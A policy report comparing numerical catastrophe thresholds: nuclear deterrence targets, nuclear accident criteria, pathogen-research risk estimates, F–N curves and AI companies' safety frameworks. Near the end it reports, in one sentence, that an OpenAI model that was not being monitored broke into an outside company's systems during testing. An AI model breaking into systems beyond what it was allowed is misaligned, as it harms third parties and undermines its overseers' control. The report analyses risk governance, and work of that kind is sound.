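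In this calculation GDP eventually falls, so farming's small share of GDP is misleading mainly before the event and in its early stages. Suppose every American harvest failed. Statisticians who valued production at the old prices would at first record a loss of under 1 per cent, and offices and factories could keep running until food stocks ran out. By the time GDP had halved, many people would already have starved. A forecaster who estimated the damage from farming's share of GDP would have given no warning. The $1 billion property-damage tests in US AI law have a similar weakness, since a transformer costs far less than the output that depends on it.

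### What GDP adds to a death count

Despite all this, measuring only deaths would be worse. Ukraine lost more than half its measured output in the 1990s, but the extra deaths came nowhere near 15 per cent of its population. The same collapse worldwide would have fallen short of Bostrom's death benchmark but probably met his GDP benchmark. Jones mentions the danger that someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system. A successful attack could bankrupt firms and stop trade around the world without killing anyone directly. Some people would die later because hospitals ran short of medicine, but investigators might never connect those deaths with the attack.

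The requirement that the fall last more than a decade also has some support from the 1930s. De Bromhead and colleagues found that the far-right vote depended on how an economy had performed over several years, not just on growth at the time of the election. A deep slump that ends in two years may do less political harm than a shallower one that lasts longer. But the requirement also makes the benchmark useless as a trigger. Quarterly GDP figures would show the fall quickly, but nobody could confirm that it had lasted more than a decade until the decade was over.

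Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it meets either the GDP benchmark or the death benchmark, so the death count covers many of the losses that GDP misses. A famine in poor countries that hardly changed world output would still count if it killed enough people. The level reading of the GDP benchmark mostly errs by leaving losses out, and the death count can include some of them. But the death count can't exclude anything the GDP benchmark wrongly includes, such as the safety moratoriums and failed forecasts that would count as devastation on the path reading. An economy that kept growing while the people in it lost all power over how it was run would meet neither benchmark.

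## How numbers have governed nuclear and biological technology

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, used a share of a population and a share of its output to decide how much damage American nuclear weapons had to be able to do. Bostrom later defined devastation with similar measures. McNamara's numbers described a catastrophe that the United States threatened to cause, while the numbers later used for nuclear accidents and pathogen research described harms that people wanted to prevent or compensate.

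### How much of the Soviet Union was enough?

McNamara wanted to limit what the armed forces could ask for. His test, "assured destruction," required that American forces be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. If Soviet leaders knew this, they would presumably not attack. To apply the test, he had to specify how much destruction was enough, and his answer changed several times.

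| Statement | Share of Soviet population | Share of Soviet industry |
|---|---|---|
| Draft memorandum to President Johnson, December 1963 | 30% | 50%, plus 150 cities |
| Memorandum to Johnson, December 1964 | 25% | More than two-thirds |
| Statement to Congress, early 1965 | 25–33% | About two-thirds |
| Statement to Congress, early 1968 | 20–25% | 50% |

McNamara (1964) tentatively gave President Johnson the 25 per cent figure in a top-secret memorandum, *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, a copy of which is held by the National Security Archive. He wrote that the question of how much destruction was needed "cannot be answered precisely", but that it seemed reasonable to assume that losing "say" 25 per cent of its people, or 55 million, and over two-thirds of its industry would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. Those deaths would have been about 1.7 per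 cent of humanity at the time, far below Bostrom's 15 per cent.

Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, called the final version of the criterion a "judgment" in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the book. The book also printed the estimates behind that judgment, which were for the Soviet Union that planners expected in 1972, with 247 million people. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

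| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per 100 warheads added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 15 million |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 11 million |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 5.5 million |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 3.3 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 1.8 million |

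The first warheads would hit the largest cities, and later ones would hit progressively smaller places. Doubling the attack from 400 warheads to 800 would destroy only 1 per cent more of Soviet industry. McNamara's final range of 20 to 25 per cent of the population corresponds to roughly 190 to 290 delivered warheads, just below the point where the damage added by each further warhead drops steeply. The requirement to destroy half of Soviet industry did not make the necessary attack any larger, because an attack that killed a fifth of the population would already have destroyed far more than half of the industry.

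So the threshold came largely from the cost of doing more damage. Cost is a sensible basis for deciding when to stop buying weapons, but weak evidence of what would deter anyone. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 per cent of its population, and still won, which might suggest a high threshold was necessary. But McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would consider the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, a threshold of 1 or 2 per cent would have been enough.

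### Did the number set the size of the arsenal?

The dates suggest that the percentages above mostly didn't determine the size of the forces. In 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended missile and bomber forces for the years up to 1967, before McNamara had settled on any of those percentages. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House advisers told Kennedy that 450 Minuteman missiles would do as much good as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered".

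The submarine fleet grew in much the same way. A Navy study that McNamara heard about in his first weeks in office had calculated that 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack, but he expanded the fleet to 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles.

By late 1966, McNamara was recommending 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 31 submarines armed with the new Poseidon missile (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). At 16 missiles per submarine, that makes 1,496 missiles, not counting bombers. If each missile carried the equivalent of one megaton, only 27 per cent would have had to reach their targets to deliver the 400 warheads in the table.

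Some of the excess was insurance against missiles being destroyed in their silos, failing in flight or being intercepted. McNamara's staff also tested the forces against Soviet threats worse than the intelligence agencies expected. But this meant that a planner who wanted more missiles could justify almost any number under the same threshold by assuming a worse threat.

The criterion did not control how the military would have used the weapons either. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a Joint Staff review from June 1964 shows that the war plan required 95 per cent damage to the top-priority nuclear targets. An attack under that plan would have done far more damage than McNamara considered sufficient.

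The number was more effective as a ceiling. Enthoven and Smith explained that the main reason for stopping at 1,000 Minuteman missiles was that more would not be worth the cost, and McNamara could use the criterion to say so to generals who wanted many more. It also helped in the dispute over missile defence, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited a new Soviet defensive system as a reason to deploy an American one. A State Department history records that analysts eventually judged the Soviet system too weak to pose a major threat to the US capability for assured destruction. Calling any Soviet advance unimportant would have been much harder without an agreed level of destruction.

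### Three Mile Island and the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides money for victims of nuclear accidents in the United States and limits the industry's liability. In 1966 Congress added a category for severe accidents, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because victims in some states might otherwise have to prove that a company had been negligent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in a later notice that when an accident qualifies, companies can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was careless, and they lose some defences based on time limits. Victims still have to prove that the accident harmed them and by how much.

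The Act's definition has no numbers. In the wording the NRC quoted when it examined Three Mile Island, an event qualifies if officials judge that it released "substantial" radiation offsite and has caused, or probably will cause, "substantial damages" to people or property offsite. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, defined both terms numerically.

- **Release.** Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion I* (2012), someone offsite must have received, or could have received, a dose above 20 rem to the whole body, 30 rem to the thyroid or 60 rem to the skin. Ground contamination above set levels also counts. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.
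- **Damage.** Under eCFR's *Criterion II*, from the online edition of the same regulations, one of three things must happen offsite. Five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days with radiation injuries. One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together at least $5 million. Or at least 50 people suffer $5,000 of damage each, with a total of at least $1 million.

According to the NRC's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence*, an accident must meet both criteria to qualify. If the agency announces in the Federal Register that it is considering an event and doesn't decide within 90 days, the event automatically does not qualify, unless the agency extends the deadline.

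The release criterion is far above the ordinary limits for radiation exposure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explains that regulators had set those limits conservatively and for other purposes, so they were unsuitable for identifying an extraordinary event. That seems reasonable, because a small leak can break a safety rule without harming anyone, and few people would want every such leak to change the burden of proof.

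On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area over the following days. In July, residents of nearby Middletown, helped by the campaign group Public Citizen, petitioned the NRC to rule that the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The agency ruled against them on 16 April 1980 (Swartz, 1980).

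The NRC (1980) based its decision on the release criterion. Official studies had estimated that nobody offsite could have received more than about 0.1 rem. Some of the plant's monitors had gone off the scale, and residents' lawyers later argued that the true doses were much higher. But doses would have had to be 200 times the official estimate to reach the whole-body threshold and change the result.

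In 1981 the plant's owners and insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement, including $20 million for economic losses, such as those of people and businesses affected by the evacuation. The settlement was several times the $5 million in the damage criterion, although it was not a finding of damage. Three Mile Island might well have qualified if regulators had needed only one criterion.

The petition had also asked for changes to the criteria. The NRC took 21 years to answer the petition, then denied it (NRC, 2000). According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Issue*, a staff paper, the agency also withdrew changes to the criteria that it had proposed in the meantime. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) described the petition as an attempt to help people harmed by the meltdown.

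The ruling may have done those people little harm. Many recovered evacuation costs and lost income without the waiver. About 2,000 others sued over illnesses, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims because they lacked adequate evidence that they had received harmful doses. The waiver would not have helped them, since victims must prove causation either way. Still, the ruling sounds absurd to most people because Three Mile Island was the worst accident in US commercial nuclear history. The criteria were designed for a narrow question about lawsuits, but the name "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" suggests a much broader one.

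Inflation has also lowered the real value of the dollar amounts, but it does not affect the dose limits. US prices have risen more than ninefold since 1968, so $5 million now represents less than a ninth of the damage it did then.

### Expected deaths from a year of pathogen research

Some scientists make pathogens more dangerous to learn how natural ones might evolve. People usually call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless biology. In 2011, two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, said they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, the US government paused funding for work that could make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible.

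The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and tried to calculate what a year of such research might cost in lives. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defined risk as probability times consequence and proceeded as follows:

1. US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens reported four infections of staff in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
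2. The chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak is between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying by 0.2 per cent gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion.
4. Between 1 and 60 per cent of infected people die. The top of the range is close to the share of known H5N1 patients who died.
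5. A pandemic would therefore kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The death tolls in step 5 don't quite follow from the earlier steps, which give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The "2 million" is probably a slip for 20 million, since a 0.01 per cent chance of 20 million deaths gives the reported 2,000 expected deaths, while the same chance of 2 million gives only 200. The mistake makes little difference to the argument.

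A second estimate used data from US government laboratories, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. At that rate, the expected toll was between 10,000 and over 10 million deaths per worker-year.

They acknowledged that the estimate might be too high, because laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. They also acknowledged that it might be too low, because many countries have weaker safety standards and the estimate counts only deaths. They did not propose a maximum acceptable number of deaths. They argued for a pause on the grounds that nobody had yet done a credible assessment and that funders should compare the benefits of these experiments with those of safer research they could fund with the same money.

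### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same infection reports and estimated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The upper end of his range for the annual probability is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks down that difference.

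| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none reported, treated as fewer than one) | 4 | Infection reports |
| Counts the 10 people with access to his laboratory instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Infection reports |
| Extra containment, equipment and training | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
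| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Reduces contacts from about 100 to one or none |
| Virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumption |

Together these changes divide the estimated risk by about 39 million. The adjustments for containment, shedding, quarantine and transmissibility account for a factor of 200,000. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would be only about 200 times lower than his critics'.

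His basic point is fair, because a laboratory that vaccinates its staff and has unusually good equipment is surely safer than average, and an estimate based on the average will overstate its risk. He also noted that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so nature is a much more likely source of the next one than his laboratory.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary and disputed most of the other factors. Zero reported infections doesn't show that the true rate is below one in 2,044, because with so few events the upper limit should be about three times higher. The original 0.2 per cent already reflected the use of vaccines and drugs in many laboratories, so Fouchier counted their benefits twice. They thought a treated, vaccinated worker would be perhaps 5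 to 8 times less infectious than an untreated one, not 100 times.

Their most damaging objection is that quarantine works only if someone knows that a worker has been exposed. In one simulation, the chance of an infection going undetected was around 5 to 15 per cent. If so, quarantine can reduce the overall risk by a factor of at most 7 to 20, even if it works perfectly in every other case. They also pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it to be harmless. Fouchier's precautions would not protect people in a building where nobody knew the virus was present.

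Multiplying safety factors is valid only if they work independently. One unnoticed mistake can defeat several at once, which makes very small probabilities like Fouchier's hard to believe. His critics' figure is also open to doubt, because it depends heavily on an unknown fatality rate. But even if their lowest estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected toll would still be 20 deaths per laboratory-year.

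Other estimates fell in between. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) suggested a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that might kill 140 million people, or 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier (2015) replied that Dutch and American inspectors had approved his procedures, and that many of the objections applied equally to research on natural pathogens.

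The US government also commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment implied a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States. That range nearly matches the one Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for a single laboratory. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two Gryphon staff members, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more basic research on laboratory accidents.

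### Why US pathogen policy relies on words and lists

None of these estimates became a limit in US policy. When the government lifted its funding pause in 2017, it required extra review for work expected to create a pathogen that was "likely" to be highly transmissible and highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably. The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* combined a list of agents and toxins with descriptions of worrying experimental outcomes, and had a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential.

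In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and a pause on such work elsewhere. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), mentions "widespread mortality" and disrupted livelihoods but quantifies neither. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, stopped considering new grants for such work (Reason, 2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took more than 14 months.

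The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If research only might produce one of the outcomes, an independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it.

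The many numbers in the policy concern procedure. The review should take 90 days where practicable. Researchers who realise that their work may be banned must report it within 24 hours, and those who fail to recognise and report it can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. The core definition doesn't specify how many deaths would be "significant".

The dispute over Fouchier's laboratory helps to show why a limit on expected deaths is hard to apply to pathogen research. If the government banned any project with more than one expected death per laboratory-year, his work would exceed the limit 2,000 times over by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. It would be well within the limit by his own probability, which implies about one expected death every 20 years even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people. Regulators in some industries do limit accidents this way,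 sometimes with F–N curves, which show how often accidents killing N or more people may occur. But they usually have better accident records to work from. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites reporting that US laboratory accidents are generally under-reported and poorly tracked.

Timing is also a problem, because a funder has to decide before an experiment, when nobody knows how transmissible or deadly its product will be. A list of agents avoids this problem because a researcher can look up whether the rules apply, but it can miss a dangerous experiment on an agent that nobody thought to list. The 2026 policy therefore moved from a mainly list-based approach to a risk-based one, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains, and can cover research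 on any biological agent.

That wider reach makes the vague wording a bigger problem. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy a "single, clear standard". But Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, warns in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The same report says that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A threshold based on expected deaths might have let many of the tuberculosis projects continue, even if the estimates were very rough.

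The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, which could make the wording more precise. Jones Day (2026) noted in November that extending the ban to privately funded research would require new legislation.

### Who chose the numbers, and who could bend them?

| Case | Who chose the number | How someone could bend it | When it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured destruction | McNamara, who also proposed the forces | Change the percentage or assume a worse Soviet threat | Before a war |
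| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Atomic Energy Commission, under a definition from Congress | Dispute the estimated dose or damage | After an accident |
| Pathogen research | Scientists on both sides; US policy adopted no limit | Choose convenient safety factors | Before an experiment |

McNamara was free to revise his threshold, and did. The nuclear accident criteria were much harder to manipulate. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so there was good reason to distrust its numbers, but it set them more than ten years before Three Mile Island, so it could not have chosen them to exclude that accident. If the NRC had lowered the dose threshold in 1980 because the public was angry, companies and insurers would have had little reason to trust any other threshold it set.

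In pathogen research, the people who know most about a laboratory's precautions often have a stake in the risk assessment. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and received funding for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors without a personal stake, and the 2026 policy partly meets this aim with an independent review body. But researchers still make the first judgement about their own projects, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers report no concern. A researcher can interpret "significant" generously as easily as they can choose a generous safety factor, but an auditor can check the safety factor more easily because it is written down.

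After Three Mile Island, regulators could compare a dose estimate with a fixed limit. With pathogens, regulators might lack clear evidence of what caused an outbreak, even if a rule applied only after harm had occurred. Some scientists think a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial caused the influenza epidemic of 1977. Fouchier disputes that the virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory but concedes that nobody knows what happened.

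## From severity to a decision: adding probability and capability

A severity threshold is not enough to decide what to do. Dams, airliners and chemical plants could all kill more than 50 people, and nobody wants to ban them for that reason alone. Policymakers also need to estimate how likely the disaster is and judge what probability people will tolerate. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which evaluators can check before a model's release.

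*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows an exception for some extreme hazards, which the regulator believes society rejects "however small the likelihood" because their consequences are too terrible. Applying this rule to human extinction, though appealing, would still require a probability threshold. Almost any advanced AI model has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so someone would have to decide which chances were small enough to ignore.

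### How an F–N curve works

On an F–N curve, *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The curve never rises as *N* increases, because every accident that kills at least 500 people also kills at least 50. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and an activity fails if its curve goes above the limit at any point.

The axes usually go up in powers of ten, and the simplest limit on such a graph is a straight line:

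*F*(*N*) = *F*₀ × (*N*₀ ÷ *N*)^*a*

Here *F*₀ is the tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least *N*₀ people, and the line has a slope of −*a*. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2.

One point on such a line comes from HSE, which proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living there, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

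HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, assumes that this point lies on a line with a slope of −1. The formula then becomes:

*F*(*N*) = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ *N*) = 0.01 ÷ *N*

At Bostrom's threshold, *N* is 1.245 billion and *F* is about 8 in a trillion. A disaster of that size would be tolerable once in 124.5 billion years, about nine times the age of the universe.

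| Deaths | Tolerable once in (slope −1) | Tolerable once in (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 100,000 years | 2 million years |
| 1 million | 100 million years | 2 trillion years |
| 830 million (10% of humanity) | 83 billion years | 1.4 billion billion years |
| 1.245 billion (15% of humanity) | 124.5 billion years | 3.1 billion billion years |

The slope reflects how the regulator weighs large disasters against small ones. If an activity lay exactly on the −1 line, accidents killing between 50 and 500 people would cause an average of one death every 43 years, and so would accidents killing between 500 and 5,000, or between 50 million and 500 million. Each death counts the same however many others die with it. On a slope of −2, the average number of deaths allowed falls by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase in accident size, so the regulator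 treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

The withdrawn guidance notes that research had questioned this extra aversion to large accidents, and it tells inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths. That seems reasonable for an accident at a chemical plant, because the rest of the country can look after the survivors. It is much less reasonable for an event that kills 15 per cent of humanity, which might destroy the institutions that the survivors depend on, or even humanity's future.

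Such limits can be 100,000 times stricter under one regulator than under another. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the rules for accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable frequency at 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at 1 in a billion.

### Why nobody could verify the limit

HSE wrote its criterion for single industrial sites and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Britain has about 1,400 major-hazard sites. If all of them were at the limit, an accident killing 50 or more people would happen at one of them about every three and a half years. Estimates from the 2000s put about 50 sites over the limit.

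A "site" has no clear equivalent in AI. A limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If it applied to each company, ten companies using their full allowance would expose the world to ten times the intended risk. The extended line is also unreasonably strict compared with natural extinction risk. On Rodriguez's figure of one natural extinction in 870,000 years, a technology that met the 124.5-billion-year limit would be over 140,000 times less likely to kill 15 per cent of people than nature is to kill everyone.

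Even if people agreed on the limit, no test could show that a technology met it. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the true accident rate is below the target requires an accident-free period about three times as long as the target interval. For the original criterion, that means 15,000 site-years without an accident that kills 50 people. Britain's 1,400 sites would accumulate that in 11 years, although the result would describe only the average site. For Bostrom's threshold, it means observing the only world we have for more than 370 billion years.

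An analyst would therefore have to calculate the probability, and any calculation can contain a mistake. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the analyst has overlooked a route to disaster, and that this route, if it exists, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year. This possibility alone adds a risk of one in a billion a year, about 124 times the limit. Fouchier's estimate of one escaped infection in 33 billion years had the same problem.

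### From a tolerable probability to a capability

Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could turn a tolerable probability into something it can test. It sets a limit on risk, builds a model of how harm could come about, and finds the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A simplified example with invented figures shows what each step involves:

1. The company chooses a severity of 1,000 deaths.
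2. It takes a tolerable probability of 1 in 100,000 a year from the extended HSE line.
3. It estimates that ten groups a year would try to use its AI model for such an attack and that its safeguards would stop nine of them.
4. The one remaining group can therefore have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding because of the model.
5. The company looks for the capability that would raise a group's chance by that much and makes it the capability threshold.

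The last step is by far the hardest. Evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to show directly that the chance was below 1 in 100,000, and nobody can ethically run even one realistic attempt at mass murder. They can test parts of the task, such as whether volunteers can complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help. Someone then has to judge how much success at that procedure would add to the chance of an attack.

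Better safeguards would make the capability threshold less strict. If they stopped 999 groups in 1,000, the tolerable chance for a group that got through would rise to 1 in 1,000. But the company would then rely on a claim about its safeguards that is just as hard to verify.

Adding probability can make rules less strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too restrictive, since a dangerous capability doesn't always lead to harm.

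### Should AI companies have risk thresholds?

The main argument for a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself. A harmless model can cross a compute or capability threshold, but if the risk estimate is right, only a dangerous model can exceed a risk threshold. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare its biological and cyber risks. Without one, it might unknowingly accept far more danger in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a threshold.

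A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable, and publishing a limit beforehand makes that harder to do. A limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so the law doesn't have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date. But regulators then have to check whether each company's risk estimate is sound, and may need to produce their own.

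AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a rate, and even its developers poorly understand why it fails. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

A risk threshold could limit which consequences of an AI model count. For example, it could cover deaths in an AI-assisted attack and exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Koessler and colleagues say criminal and accident law already set limits of this kind. They are responding to the objection that a general-purpose model resembles electricity, and that its maker can't foresee or take responsibility for everything people do with it.

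Asking separate assessors about separate steps partly counters the incentive to produce low estimates. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that someone has the idea, another the chance that they acquire the pathogen, and others the chances that they produce, prepare and release it. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. However, someone still has to combine the estimates, and the steps may not be independent.

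Setting a limit also requires difficult value judgements about how much weight future generations deserve, how much benefit could justify a death, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

They advise using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company may also use them directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with the limit before a release. Neither decision should rest on the estimate alone while estimates remain so unreliable. For example, if a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release, or run more thorough tests.

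British safety regulation offers another option, a middle category between acceptable and unacceptable risk. For a member of the public, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Under such a rule, an AI company could not stop improving its safeguards just because its risk estimate had fallen below the upper limit.

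Any of these rules would need a baseline. When AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes. But each company could argue that its rivals' models already provide the same dangerous help, so its own adds almost nothing. If every company did this, the total risk could grow without any of them exceeding its limit.

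### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the figures are 40 and 200 times those in California's law.

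The framework doesn't specify an acceptable probability for such harm. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, evaluators can measure it, and the harm would be both new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "New" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Three areas qualify, each with two capability thresholds.

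| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
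| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. Only the Critical threshold for biology includes a death toll, possibly in the millions.

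In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) writes that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

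The top two of the three tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the High and Critical capability thresholds almost word for word, even though the death toll in the definition of severe harm is at least 40 times lower, which might be expected to bring much stricter thresholds. OpenAI could argue that a model able to help novices make biological weapons is dangerous under either definition. But if the thresholds stay the same when the severity figure changes this much, the figure can't have had much influence on where OpenAI set them.

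The capability thresholds have nonetheless led a company to act without anyone first having to count deaths or agree on a probability. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

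The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and Constantin adds that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Capability tests can also be wrong. OpenAI underestimated what another model could do and so was not monitoring it when it broke into an outside company's systems during testing.

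### Twelve companies without a stated probability

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation SaferAI, compares the published safety policies of 12 AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for this work. Other researchers on the team reviewed the initial scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

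Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, while OpenAI scored 33 and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor already follows.

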